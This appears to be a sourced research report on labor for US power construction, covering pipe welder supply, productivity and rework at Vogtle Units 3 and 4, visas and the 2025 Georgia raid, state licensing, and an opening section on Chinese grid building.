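Eight bad welds led the French utility EDF to postpone fuel loading at its Flamanville 3 reactor by about three years, to the end of 2022, and to raise its cost estimate by €1.5 billion. The French regulator required EDF in 2019 to redo the welds, which are located where the main steam lines pass through the containment building. The welders' skill was only part of the problem, because EDF had also failed to pass its stricter requirements on to the contractors in time. The repairs were much slower because other crews had already built around the pipes when the flaws were found.

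### How many pipe welders there are

Nobody keeps a national count of people qualified to weld pressure pipe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers* reports 457,300 jobs in 2024, but 61% were in manufacturing and only 8%, or about 37,000, were with specialty trade contractors. O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends*, which uses a later edition of the projections, puts the national total at 437,700 in 2025 and projected growth by 2035 at just 2%.

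Many pipe welders are counted as pipefitters rather than welders. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* gives 504,500 jobs in 2024, including plumbers who do household repairs. About 4% of these workers, or 20,000, worked in heavy and civil engineering construction. Two-thirds worked for plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors, a category that covers both household plumbers and large firms that install power plant piping. Union membership figures also combine pipe welders with other trades. BIC Magazine's *UA addressing workforce shortage one certification at a time* (2017) put the UA's membership at about 340,000 in the United States and Canada, including plumbers, sprinkler fitters and cooling technicians.

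These figures suggest that tens of thousands of people can weld pressure pipe and fewer are ready to work on thick alloy steam lines. That is a small fraction of all welders and pipefitters, but well above the few hundred to 1,600 welders estimated for 50 gigawatts of gas plants.

**The shortage estimate.** Reports of a welder shortage usually cite the American Welding Society, a trade and standards body. Its latest forecast, *Where Are the Welders?* (2025), projects a need for 320,500 new welders by 2029. Like the federal figures for electricians, this is a count of openings rather than a shortfall. It is the sum of current vacancies, job growth and turnover, according to the society's *Shining a light on the welding workforce*.

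The American Welding Society's *New AWS Welding Workforce Data Website Shines a Light* forecast in 2021 that the country would need 314,000 new welding professionals by 2024, and its *WeldingWorkforceData.com highlights new labor market data* later forecast a need for 336,000 by 2026. The society's estimate of the welding workforce rose from 750,000 in 2021 to 771,000 in 2024, so employers evidently filled most of the openings. The number of people nearing retirement fell only slightly, from more than 160,000 in 2021 to about 157,000 in the latest forecast.

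The society's 2024 forecast works out to 82,500 openings a year, or about 11% of the workforce. In the federal projections, welder openings were about 46,000 a year, or 10% of employment, and nearly all came from turnover. The Washington Post's *The skilled trade shortage* (2026) nevertheless cites the federal figure as evidence that supply is falling behind.

The forecast is also a poor guide to pipe welding because the American Welding Society leaves out pipefitters, though it counts boilermakers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers, metal fabricators and welding machine operators along with ordinary welders. A rise in demand for air ducts would therefore affect the forecast more directly than a rise in demand for steam pipe.

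### Training time

Technical schools teach basic welding in 6 to 18 months, according to the American Welding Society, while welding apprenticeships take three or four years. Union pipefitters train for five years, according to the United Association's *Piping Professionals*, but they learn much more than welding and can qualify to weld some pipe long before they finish. University of Illinois Facilities & Services reports that one apprentice, Brandon Lovett, earned two United Association pipe welding certificates before the end of the second year.

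The number of pipe welders could therefore grow faster than the number of licensed electricians. A school that taught only pipe welding could give trainees many more hours of practice in a year than an apprenticeship on a construction site would. It would need welding booths, practice pipe and experienced instructors. The UA already has more than 300 training centers in North America, according to the International Code Council. But some states also require pipefitters to hold a license, and getting one takes longer than passing a weld test.

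In *The Modern-Day Welder Retention Playbook*, Brown (2026) attributes hiring problems partly to employers losing promising candidates, and describes a "pipeline failure" rather than a simple labor gap. If that is right, employers could gain welders by hiring and supporting trainees better, without waiting for new schools.

### Competition for the same people

Terminals that export liquefied natural gas compete most directly with gas plants for pipe welders. They need large amounts of pipe that can withstand about −160°C, and each can employ thousands of workers at the peak of construction. In 2025, developers approved new terminals or expansions in Louisiana and Texas, including Louisiana LNG, CP2, Port Arthur and Rio Grande. The American Welding Society lists the Gulf Coast among the main places where pipe welders work, so a gas plant in Texas may have to recruit the same welders. Welders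 who move between terminals and gas plants may need to pass another test, but they don't have to retrain.

Data centers compete more for pipefitters than for the most specialized welders. Their chilled water runs at much lower temperatures and pressures than steam, so the pipe is thinner and crews usually X-ray fewer joints. Gusto found that plumbers and pipefitters earned 20% more in data center counties, which is consistent with strong local demand. Chip factories need very clean stainless steel tubing, which crews often join with small machines that carry the arc around the tube. In 2023, the chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment.

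### What held up gas projects

Equipment was a clear constraint in early 2025. That February, the energy company Engie withdrew planned gas plants from a Texas state loan program, citing difficulty obtaining equipment. Fifteen months later, the Barron's article *How a Shortage of Electricians Could Derail the AI Boom* (2026) reported that turbine production was rising. GE Vernova, the leading turbine maker, said that turbines "are really not the gating item" for data centers and pointed to a shortage of firms that engineer and build plants. Rob Gaudette, chief executive of the power producer NRG, said there were too few qualified crews.

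Both companies have reasons to see it this way. GE Vernova sells turbines, and NRG had already arranged to buy some from it, so NRG's next problem was construction. A developer without a turbine on order could still face a long wait. Neither executive singled out welders or named a plant that had finished late for lack of them.

Permits have delayed pipelines longer than labor has. The 303-mile Mountain Valley Pipeline, from West Virginia to Virginia, opened in June 2024, more than five years late, mainly because of court challenges and permit disputes. Mechanized welding can also reduce the number of welders a long pipeline needs.

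As with relay technicians, a developer in a hurry could afford to pay welders far more. At $100 an hour, forty welders working 50 hours a week cost $200,000 a week, while each week of delay on a $2 billion plant would cost about $3.8 million at the same 10% financing cost.

It is harder to replace a contractor that can plan the job, buy the materials, supervise hundreds of people and absorb losses if costs rise. Zachry, the lead contractor on the Golden Pass gas export terminal in Texas, filed for bankruptcy in 2024 after large cost overruns there. Losses like that make other contractors more reluctant to promise a fixed price. To deal with this problem, NRG signed an agreement with GE Vernova and the contractor Kiewit that secured both turbines and construction capacity for several plants.

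## What did Vogtle Units 3 and 4 show about labor productivity?

Vogtle Units 3 and 4, two 1,102-megawatt AP1000 reactors in Georgia, are the first new American reactors in more than 30 years. Few power projects have such a detailed public record of construction labor. Georgia's Public Service Commission decides how much of the cost customers pay, so Georgia Power, which owns 45.7% of the project, sent it progress reports twice a year, and monitors working for the commission's staff checked them. The record shows that craft workers needed about two-thirds more hours than budgeted. Rework, waiting and unrealistic schedules were among the main reasons.

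### Cost, dates and workforce

Westinghouse, which designed the AP1000, agreed in 2008 to build the plant for an essentially fixed price. At the end of September 2016, when Unit 3 should already have been running, monitors put construction at roughly 36% complete, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over management and hired Bechtel as the construction contractor. The table uses figures from the Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), written for the commission's staff, except for Unit 4's final date.

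| | Original plan | 2018 plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without financing | $10 billion | $17.1 billion | About $21 billion |
| Unit 3 in service | April 2016 | November 2021 | July 2023 |
| Unit 4 in service | April 2017 | November 2022 | April 2024 |

The last two cost figures leave out about $3.7 billion that Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, paid toward the project after the bankruptcy. With that payment included, the project cost about $25 billion, two and a half times the original plan. The Associated Press put the total at nearly $35 billion with financing also included.

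More than 5,000 people worked at the Vogtle site in early 2016, according to Georgia CEO's *14th VCM Report Highlights Vogtle Progress through End of 2015* (2016). The US Department of Energy puts the peak at about 9,000. If the site averaged 5,000 workers over ten years, the two reactors took 50,000 person-years, or about 23 per megawatt. That is nearly five times EPA's estimate for a combined-cycle gas plant.

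### Hours spent and hours earned

The project measured labor productivity with a cost performance index, which divides the hours that crews spent by the hours they earned, so a higher number is worse. If the budget allows 100 hours to pull a set of cables, the crew earns 100 hours for finishing the job, however long the work takes. If the crew spends 166 hours, the index is 1.66.

Georgia Power reported a final index of about 1.66 for Bechtel's direct construction work, meaning that each hour of work produced only about 36 minutes of budgeted progress. A 2019 review by the Georgia Public Service Commission noted that the index covered only direct labor, so it left out supervisors, subcontractors and testing staff.

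The index also depends on how realistic the budget was. The Vogtle Monitoring Group considered the assumed installation rates unachievable, particularly for pipefitters and electricians, so part of the 1.66 reflects optimistic planning rather than slow work. Early readings overstated productivity because crews got credit for work that inspectors later rejected.

Productivity was already poor under Westinghouse. Around the time of its bankruptcy, monitors found no improvement and reported that four core activities had slipped an average of 325 days in a year, according to Power Magazine.

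Bechtel's crews also fell behind. *Direct Testimony of Don Grace* (Grace, 2020) tracked a schedule index, which divides the hours of work planned for a week by the hours earned. From June 2019 to mid-March 2020, the index averaged 1.42 on Unit 3 and 1.35 on Unit 4, so crews completed roughly 70% to 75% of the planned work. The cumulative index for Unit 3 looked much better, at 1.13 in February 2020, because each new schedule removed past delays from the calculation.

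In the worst period, from January 2021 to February 2022, the owners spent more than $2.6 billion, yet the estimated cost of the remaining work rose by $0.2 billion. Crews were finding new problems faster than they completed the work.

### Where the hours went

*Direct Testimony of Timothy Chitester, Mark Gentry, and Kimberly Reome* breaks down the $6.1 billion by which costs grew after the 2017 estimate. It attributes $1.6 billion to delay, at $94 million a month, and $1.3 billion to low productivity. Another $606 million went to living allowances, wage incentives, taxes and other items that the original estimate had omitted. About $1.2 billion didn't fit any of the testimony's categories.

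The Vogtle Monitoring Group used the higher 2018 plan as its baseline and attributed $1.7 billion of the roughly $4 billion overrun to delay and $2.3 billion to slow or faulty work. It blamed management for nearly all the causes other than the pandemic. Chitester and colleagues, whom Georgia Power hired, considered management's actions reasonable. Both sides were giving evidence in a dispute over who should pay, but they agree that low productivity added more than a billion dollars beyond the cost of the delays.

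None of the three accounts gives a dollar figure for every cause. The table converts Georgia Power's figures from the company's share to the whole project.

| Cause | Evidence | Cost assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or changed design | One Unit 3 building needed 63% more reinforcing steel than estimated | $335 million for technical changes, $130 million for extra quantities (Chitester and colleagues) |
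| Rework | With newly discovered work, over half of Unit 3 craft hours in the year to September 2022 | About $580 million, including delay (Georgia Power) |
| Waiting for work packages | 3 to 6 weeks of work ready, against a goal of 13 | No separate figure |
| Absenteeism | 11–14% in spring 2019, peaking at 22–30% in spring 2020 | No separate figure |
| Turnover and inexperience | Difficulty attracting and keeping qualified workers, including electricians | No separate figure |
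| Pandemic | Three to four months of lost schedule | About $440 million (Georgia Power) |

A work package contains what a crew needs to start a task, such as drawings and instructions. Managers kept hiring to catch up with the schedule even though too few packages were ready, and the Vogtle Monitoring Group described thousands of idle hours as a result. A shortage of workers can't explain those idle hours, and hiring more people would have added to them.

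The design was also less complete than it appeared. Georgia Power reported in 2017 that engineering was about 95% complete, but electricians still had to choose routes on site for lighting, communications and fire detection cables, then mark them on the drawings. The monitors thought engineers should have worked out more of the cable routes before construction began.

According to the monitors, absenteeism was already about four times the industry standard before the pandemic. Absent workers don't necessarily add to the hours spent, but they can delay the rest of a crew. At 12.5% absence, a site needs to employ 114 people to have 100 at work, and at 26% it needs 135.

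Inexperience is the hardest cause to measure. *Vogtle 3 & 4 Challenges Faced & Overcome* (Echols, 2024) lists rebuilding a nuclear workforce after 30 years and competing for craft labor in a strong economy among the project's main challenges. IEEFA, an energy research group critical of the project, also cites high staff turnover. Inexperience and turnover probably both contributed to the rework, but the cost figures don't separate mistakes by new workers from mistakes by experienced workers who were given poor instructions.

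### The module factory

The AP1000's designers planned to move much of the work off site. A factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, would weld steel wall and floor sections weighing up to 44 tons, and crews in Georgia would join them into larger modules. Design World reported that an executive of Georgia Power's parent company told regulators in 2008 that in a closed environment "your productivity goes way up".

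An audit led to a halt in critical module work in 2010 at the factory, which Shaw owned, according to ENR's *Witness to the Origins of a Huge Nuclear Construction Flop*. Shaw Modular Solutions promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in its *SMS response to NRC letter* (2011) that it would address training, procedures and management oversight.

Hals and Flitter reported in Reuters in 2017 on neglected tests, parts with the wrong dimensions, and managers who told employees to cover up damage to a dropped section. Missing signatures held up one section for more than eight months. It was one of 72 that formed a 2.2-million-pound module, which crews installed more than two years late. ENR's *Nuke Project Workers Conspired to Cheat Welder Tests* reported that workers conspired to cheat on welder qualification tests and that one worker lost their job after pointing out faulty reinforcing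 steel.

The plant's owners ordered the factory to stop work in 2013. The state's monitor judged that the factory did not start making acceptable modules until June 2015, ten months before Unit 3's original completion date. CB&I, which bought Shaw in 2013, blamed later delays on Westinghouse and several thousand design changes.

The work still required qualified welders, inspectors and finished drawings after it moved to Louisiana. The same factory also supplied V.C. Summer, a sister project in South Carolina whose owners abandoned it in 2017, so bad management at one factory could delay four reactors. Prefabrication worked better later, when Georgia Power used modular floors in one of Unit 4's buildings and found that crews could install pipe and cable supports more efficiently.

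### The cable rework

A nuclear plant has duplicate safety systems, and their cables must stay apart so that a single event, such as a fire, can't disable both. The industry standard for this separation is IEEE 384. In late 2020, Southern Nuclear noticed that electricians on Unit 3 were violating the standard. A wider check found about 600 problems in 64 rooms.

The NRC sent a special inspection team from June 21 to July 2, 2021 (NRC, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4*, 2021). It reported, among other findings, that some safety cables were less than an inch from ordinary ones. That November, the NRC confirmed two violations and increased its oversight of Unit 3 (NRC, 2021).

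Southern Nuclear's own investigation concluded that managers had not properly enforced construction standards. The monitors also blamed poor training and a decision to put off inspections. Crews had reported work as complete before anyone inspected it, so the same mistakes spread from room to room. In early 2022, the number of unfinished electrical inspection reports grew from roughly 20,000 to more than 25,000.

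The rush to start testing created more rework. Crews sometimes pulled a single cable so testers could begin on one component. When the crews pulled the remaining cables later, they often damaged the first one and had to reopen fire seals in the walls.

Fixing the cables and clearing the inspection backlog cost about $66 million for the whole project, based on Georgia Power's figures, while the resulting delay cost about $360 million. Hiring a few more inspectors in 2019 would probably have saved many times what it cost.

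### What Unit 4 gained

Southern Nuclear expanded electrical training, took over quality control from the contractor and checked Unit 4 for the same faults. The effect is clearest in the period between hot functional testing and fuel loading. Hot functional testing runs the plant's systems at operating temperature and pressure without nuclear fuel.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly schedule index, June 2019 to March 2020 | 1.42 | 1.35 |
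| Start of hot functional testing to start of fuel loading | 18 months | 5 months |
| Start of fuel loading to commercial service | 9 months | 8 months |
| Delay compared with the 2018 plan | 20 months | 17 months |
| NRC inspection hours, 2022 estimate (NRC) | 43,300 | 28,500 |

Unit 4's crews were only slightly closer to schedule than Unit 3's in 2019 and early 2020, though Grace found that managers had probably moved workers from Unit 4 to Unit 3 then. Unit 4 improved most at the end, when crews avoided most of the electrical rework that Unit 3 had needed. Starting up the reactor took almost as long as it had at Unit 3, partly because of a faulty coolant pump and vibrating pipes.

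Chitester and colleagues found that labor productivity for piping and electrical work was better on Unit 4 than on Unit 3, but their testimony doesn't give the index for each unit. Southern Company has said that Unit 4 cost about 20% less than Unit 3, but that figure is hard to check because the cost tables in the state filings combine the two units. If costs fell by 20% with every doubling of the number built, the fourth reactor would cost 36% less than the first.

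Earlier American reactors did not follow that pattern. In a 2020 study of five decades of data, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. Indirect costs such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The study also cites evidence that craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and conflicts between trades. Vogtle's crews sat idle for much the same reasons.

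The same study found that labor productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry expected. This figure isn't directly comparable with the index of 1.66 because the two use different baselines. Bechtel's budget dates from 2017, after years of trouble at the site, while the study compared the worst results with the industry's general expectations.

### Gas plants and substations

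Much of Vogtle's extra work came from rules that don't apply to other power projects. A gas plant has no nuclear safety cables to separate, and its builders can change the design without a federal license amendment. Adding 66% to the earlier labor estimates for gas would therefore be a mistake. EPA's estimate also reflects actual employment, so it already includes ordinary waiting and rework. An index like Vogtle's is more useful for questioning a contractor's budget, which may assume that everything goes right.

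The management failures at Vogtle could happen on any large site. Builders of gas plants and data centers can also hire electricians before their drawings and materials are ready, or start testing while crews are still pulling cable nearby. Substations are less prone to these problems because they are smaller and utilities reuse many designs, but late inspections are a risk there too, since a wiring mistake can be repeated on every relay panel before anyone finds it. For a developer short of electricians, having several weeks of work ready for each crew may add more capacity than hiring beginners.

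### The next AP1000s

A May 2025 executive order called for ten large reactors to be under construction in the United States by 2030. That October, Westinghouse and its owners, Brookfield and Cameco, announced an $80 billion partnership with the federal government to build new reactors. They said a national program would create more than 100,000 construction jobs. Ten AP1000s built in pairs would need about 45,000 workers if every site reached Vogtle's peak workforce at the same time, so the companies do not seem to be counting on much smaller crews.

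Supporters expect the hours per reactor to fall because the design is now complete and builders can repeat it. Vogtle is better evidence that the design is complete than that builders can repeat it, since Unit 4's gains came while many of the same people were still on site. Brookfield is trying to revive the two unfinished reactors at V.C. Summer, which could need experienced crews sooner than a new plant would.

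No public record shows where Vogtle's workers went after Unit 4 opened in April 2024. If its electricians leave the trade at the rates used earlier, 3.2% to 8.5% a year, about 60% to 80% of them would still be in it in 2030. Many could be working on data centers, and a new project would have to outbid those employers. Welders can requalify quickly, but it will be harder to bring back the supervisors and planners who spent several years learning the order in which to install pipe and cable in an AP1000's crowded rooms.

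## Can workers from abroad or from other states fill the gap?

Immigrants do much of the construction work in the United States, but a smaller share of the electrical work. In 2024, they made up a record 26.3% of the construction workforce and about a third of workers in the trades, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Which States and Construction Trades Depend the Most on Immigrant Workers?* (2026). The share was 57% among drywall installers, 43% among laborers and 35% among carpenters. Trades such as electrical work and plumbing attract fewer immigrants because they take longer to learn and often require a license. Probably about a fifth of electricians, or roughly 160,000 people, are foreign-born.

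Existing visas could add perhaps a few thousand electrical workers within two years, many of them for short stays. A new visa for the trades could add far more, but only Congress can create one.

### Visas for electricians, lineworkers and engineers

The H-2B visa lets employers fill temporary jobs outside farming when they can't find qualified Americans. The annual cap is 66,000, half for each six months, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Homeland Security allowed up to 64,716 more. According to Fredrikson, another law firm, employers had to attest that they faced severe financial loss without the workers, and 46,226 of the extra visas were open only to people who had held H-2B status in the previous three years.

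Employers reached the H-2B visa cap for the second half of the fiscal year by March 20, as Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-2B Work Visa Cap for Second Half of Fiscal Year* (2026) reported. By April 21, they had also used up the 27,736 extra visas for April jobs, according to *Cap Reached for Second Allocation of Returning Worker H-2B Visas* (2026), a notice from USCIS, the federal immigration agency.

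Hotels, landscapers and seafood processors are the main users of the H-2B visa. An electrical contractor can also apply if it shows that its own need for workers is temporary. The rules allow a one-time need of up to three years, which might fit a single large data center, but a contractor that builds one data center after another may not qualify.

Canadians and Mexicans can get TN status for jobs on a list of professions in the North American trade agreement. TN status has no annual cap and lasts up to three years at a time, and it can be renewed. The list includes engineers, so a Canadian commissioning or protection engineer with a degree can usually qualify, but it doesn't include electricians or lineworkers. Some technicians who work directly under an engineer can also qualify, though federal guidance excludes the construction trades from that category.

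Electricians and lineworkers can get permanent residence through an **EB-3** visa if the job requires at least two years of training or experience. The employer must first get a labor certification by showing that no qualified American is available at the usual local wage. The cap is about 40,000 visas a year across all occupations, and workers' spouses and children count toward it. In October 2025, visas were available to people from most countries only if their employers had applied for the certification before April 2023. For Indians, the cutoff was August 2013. A contractor who starts now is therefore unlikely to hire anyone through EB-3 within two years.

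Under State Department guidance, a foreign technician can enter on a B-1 business visa to install, service or repair industrial equipment that an American buyer bought abroad. The sales contract must require the seller to provide the service, the technician must have unique knowledge, and no American company may pay the technician's wages. The visa doesn't cover building or construction work, except for people who only supervise or train others. Citizens of countries in the visa waiver program can do the same work for up to 90 days with an online authorization called ESTA.

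A Korean transformer maker could therefore send technicians to assemble its transformer, fill it with oil and test it. They couldn't pull the control cables from the transformer to the relay panels, because that counts as ordinary construction. Business visits can therefore supply some of the scarcest specialists but are almost no help in hiring electricians.

### The Georgia raid

On September 4, 2025, federal agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Ellabell, Georgia, and detained 475 people. They included 317 South Koreans (Kang, *Georgia Hyundai ICE Raid*, 2026) and about 145 people from Mexico and elsewhere in Latin America (Legal Planet, *Immigration Law is Environmental Law*, 2025). The search warrant named four people, none of whom were among the detained Koreans (Han, *Over 300 Korean workers take legal action against US gov't*, 2026).

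Nearly all the Koreans had come as short-term visitors. Asia Business Daily's *First Meeting of Korea-U.S. Visa Working Group* reported that 170 had ESTA authorization and 146 had B-1 business or B-2 tourist visas. The authorities said they suspected the detainees of living or working in the country illegally. Charles Kuck, a lawyer for four of the Koreans, told the Associated Press that many were engineers and equipment installers doing work the B-1 visa allows. PBS News (2025) reported that they had planned to stay 75 days at most.

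Korean suppliers had tried to use the E-2, a longer-term visa that lets investors from certain countries bring in essential employees. Asia News Network's *Visa clash overshadows Korean role in building American factories, creating new jobs* cites an immigration attorney who said that more than 95% of applications succeeded until mid-2024, but only one or two in ten after that. This is one attorney's account, but it would explain why companies with tight deadlines relied on business visits.

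Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said a week after the raid that it would delay the plant's opening by two to three months, according to Fortune (2025). At the 10% financing cost used earlier, each month of delay on the finished $4.3 billion plant would cost about $36 million. Insurance Journal's *Immigration Raid Disruptions Spread, Casting Pall on Korea Investment* (2025) reported that the disruption also spread to other LG sites and that LG recalled everyone who had entered on ESTA.

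The Koreans flew home after about a week in detention. By mid-November, roughly 50 engineers had returned to the United States, and the government had restored more than 100 B-1 visas, according to ABC News' *Some South Korean workers return to Georgia battery plant after ICE raid* (2025). Construction has since resumed. In September 2026, more than 300 of the workers began filing claims for damages against federal agencies.

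The rule that lets foreign technicians install imported equipment is older than the raid. In talks with South Korea that September, American officials confirmed that it applied to Korean investment projects, and days later they published a State Department fact sheet on it. The State Department said the fact sheet applies to every nationality, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Hagåtña.

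The US embassy in Seoul also opened a help desk for Korean investors. According to The Korea Times' *US Embassy in Korea launches dedicated desk to support corporate travelers* (2025), large companies can now apply for visas together with their subcontractors, whose staff had faced closer scrutiny when applying separately. Notes on the visa give the worker's employer and the project's expected completion date, which should help the holder at the border or in a raid.

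In December 2025, the State Department added a B-1 category for "specialized trainers", who teach American workers to use equipment or processes from abroad. Unlike the rule for installers, this category doesn't require the sales contract to include the training. A trainer could help an American crew learn to commission a foreign-made breaker, but couldn't stay on as a member of the crew.

A year after the raid, Kang found that Korean companies were sending fewer people and hiring more locally, but still struggled to find technicians with the right experience. The US had not created a visa for short-term technical workers. Installation, training and trial production often overlap in a new factory, so companies still have to judge which tasks a visitor is allowed to do.

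### Enforcement and construction labor

Stricter immigration enforcement disrupted some construction sites in 2025, but it's hard to tell how many workers the industry lost. In a survey that summer by the Associated General Contractors and NCCER, 28% of firms said enforcement had affected them directly or indirectly in the previous six months. About 10% said workers had left or stayed away because of actual or rumored enforcement, and 20% said their subcontractors had lost workers.

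Ken Simonson, the contractors' chief economist, told Construction Dive that immigration had so far been "the dog that didn't bite", but he expected more enforcement at construction sites in 2026. Fewer immigrants are also arriving. Construction Dive cited a Brookings estimate that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the country than entered it in 2025. Either a loss of immigrants or demand from data centers could equally explain the recent rise in construction wages.

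An earlier immigration crackdown, Secure Communities, gives better evidence about cause and effect because it reached counties at different times between 2008 and 2013. The economists Troup Howard, Mengqi Wang and Dayin Zhang found that after the program reached a county, the construction workforce shrank and builders put up fewer homes. US-born workers also did less construction work, because many of their jobs depended on tasks that immigrants had been doing.

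Fortune (2026) reported that electricians also have less work when there are fewer laborers on a site. On a power project, grading and foundations come first, so a missing concrete crew can leave licensed electricians waiting. Immigration enforcement could therefore slow electrical work even if few electricians are deported.

### Licenses across state lines

An electrician who is qualified in one state may not be allowed to work alone in another. States set their own training hours and exams, and choose which edition of the National Electrical Code to adopt and how to amend it, though Illinois, New York and Pennsylvania leave most licensing to cities and counties. Lineworkers and relay technicians usually don't need a state license, which is one reason they can follow projects around the country more easily than electricians can.

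Under a reciprocity agreement, one state accepts another's license without a new exam. Electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama or Arkansas have had a simpler route to a Texas license since November 2025, according to The Texas Tribune. That year, Texas lawmakers also told the state's licensing agency to make as many of these agreements as it can with states that have comparable training and testing. Cameron Dodd, political director of the electricians' union in Austin, said it was too early to see results but expected the agreements to help large projects such as data centers.

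The gain for Texas will probably be small. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, likely more than twice as many as the three other states combined. If 2% of the electricians in those states moved to Texas, it would gain several hundred. Reciprocity doesn't increase the number of electricians nationwide, although it can save electricians weeks of waiting between jobs.

Electricians trained abroad have more trouble getting licensed than those from other states. State boards generally require them to pass an exam on the American electrical code and to provide proof of hours from past employers, which can be difficult to get from another country. If a board rejects the foreign hours, an experienced electrician may have to start again as an apprentice.

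Electricians trained abroad have to relearn some things. A blue wire is neutral in Europe but live in a typical American 208-volt system. Wire sizes, voltages and grounding rules differ too. But someone who has wired factories for ten years doesn't need four more years to learn the differences, so CSIS recommends short bridge courses and a standard way to verify foreign skills.

Canada and Australia have gone further. Canadian provinces issue their own trade certificates, but an electrician who passes the national Red Seal exam can work in any province without another test. Experienced immigrants can take the exam without repeating an apprenticeship if a province accepts their work history.

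Australia assesses many foreign electricians before they move. Those who pass the technical assessment can get a provisional license, work under supervision and take a course on Australian rules. They usually qualify for a full license after about a year. This system would suit the United States better than Red Seal because it teaches electricians the standards they don't know and lets them start paid construction work immediately.

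### The dispute over a visa for the trades

Supporters of a faster visa argue that training takes too long. CSIS wants to put domestic training first, but says the country will also need "reasonable immigration solutions" in the short run. It points out that an idle data center can strand hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Slow Boring's *Immigration can power American energy* proposes "Energy Visas" for skilled workers at clean energy companies. Korean businesses want a narrower visa for technicians on short assignments.

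In a 2023 survey cited by the Center for Global Development, 86% of solar employers reported some difficulty finding qualified workers, and electricians were among the hardest to find. But a survey like this doesn't show whether employers offered enough pay to attract them.

Restrictionists say the real issue is pay. In *Jobs Americans Will Do*, written for the Center for Immigration Studies, Richwine (2025) found that US-born workers were a majority in 520 of 525 occupations. Richwine argues that employers who complain of a shortage mean that too few Americans accept the wages employers prefer to pay, and that wages would rise without immigration.

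National pay figures support this argument for ordinary electricians, whose median pay has lagged behind that of other workers. The argument is less convincing for specialists, because higher pay can't produce a relay technician with five years of experience within a year.

Unions worry that employers will use visas to avoid training Americans, and that workers whose visas depend on one employer can't easily complain or leave. In negotiations over a 2013 Senate immigration bill, which later died in the House, unions secured a limit of 15,000 construction visas a year and pressed to exclude skilled jobs such as electricians and crane operators. The Migration Policy Institute's *The Role of Immigrant Workers in the Green Transition*, which favors better use of immigrant workers, also warns that relying on them alone could undermine long-term workforce development.

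A visa program could address the strongest union objections if it let workers change employers, required union-scale pay, and made each employer take on apprentices. Contractors looking for cheap labor would have little reason to use such a program, but a developer facing millions of dollars in delay costs would still have good reason to.

### How many workers could come within two years

The estimates below are rough. They assume that electrical workers get 1% to 2% of the roughly 130,000 H-2B visas available in a year. They also assume 1,000 to 3,000 additional business visits a year to install power equipment, each lasting 75 days. For comparison, the U.S. embassy in Seoul planned about 5,000 extra visa interviews for all kinds of Korean business travelers.

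| Route | Who could come | Possible addition within two years |
|---|---|---|
| H-2B | Electricians, lineworkers, helpers | 1,300 to 2,600 at a time, many for under a year |
| TN | Canadian and Mexican engineers | 200 to 1,000 |
| EB-3 | Electricians, lineworkers | Almost none from new applications |
| B-1 and ESTA | Equipment makers' technicians | 200 to 600 person-years of work a year |
| State reciprocity | Licensed electricians | None nationally; several hundred for Texas |
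| New visa for 10,000 electricians a year | Experienced electricians | Up to 20,000, if Congress acted at once |

The existing routes add up to about 2,000 to 4,000 workers, at most half a percent of the country's electricians, though the specialists among them could still matter a great deal to individual projects. A new visa for 10,000 electricians a year could bring in about as many qualified people over two years as American apprenticeships produce in one. By the earlier estimates, they could do most or all of the electrical work in 50 gigawatts of data centers built over five years. Once licensed, they could also supervise apprentices, which would ease the limit on training.

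The United States could probably find 20,000 electricians abroad who are willing to come. India, Mexico and the Philippines each have large numbers of electricians, and American wages are several times higher than wages there. People who have commissioned high-voltage substations are much scarcer, and their own countries need them. The Migration Policy Institute cites a model that projects a worldwide shortfall of 7 million "green workers" by 2030. That figure includes many non-electrical occupations, but it suggests that the United States would compete with other countries for the same people. Immigrants already make up 26% of Australia's renewable energy workers.

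China has the largest workforce with recent experience building high-voltage lines and substations, but it is unlikely to supply workers for the American grid because both governments treat power infrastructure as a national security matter.

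## How does China staff and organise fast grid and power plant construction?

China added 550 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it wind and solar, and 47,529 km of power lines at 220 kilovolts or more, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026). Grid investment was 639.5 billion yuan, about $94 billion. Xinhua's *China's State Grid H1 fixed-asset investment tops 310 bln yuan* (2026) reported that State Grid, the larger of the two national grid companies, invested 12.6% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

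China seems to build long power lines quickly mainly by having many crews work on them at once. Individual crews don't appear to be unusually fast. Most of the evidence comes from grid companies and state media, which report milestones more readily than delays and seldom give total labor hours.

### Who does the work

State Grid runs the network in 26 provinces and regions, and China Southern Power Grid covers five in the south. Both plan, own and manage their projects. State Grid's annual social responsibility report, *社会责任报告 2025* (2026), lists a division for ultra-high-voltage projects (direct current at 800 kilovolts or more, or alternating current at 1,000 kilovolts), a branch for building them, a purchasing company and a technical college.

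Construction subsidiaries of the provincial grid companies do much of the line and substation work. Two state-owned engineering groups, PowerChina and Energy China, design and build many of the power plants and also take on grid projects. Each has more than 100,000 employees. Subcontractors supply much of the manual labor, often rural migrants. State Grid writes in its report that it is still correcting illegal subcontracting, which suggests that it has trouble controlling who works on its sites.

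Vocational colleges train many of the younger technicians. State Grid has also opened 20 academies for skilled workers. It reported creating more than 40,000 direct jobs in 2025 but did not say how many were in construction.

### Pay, hours and certificates

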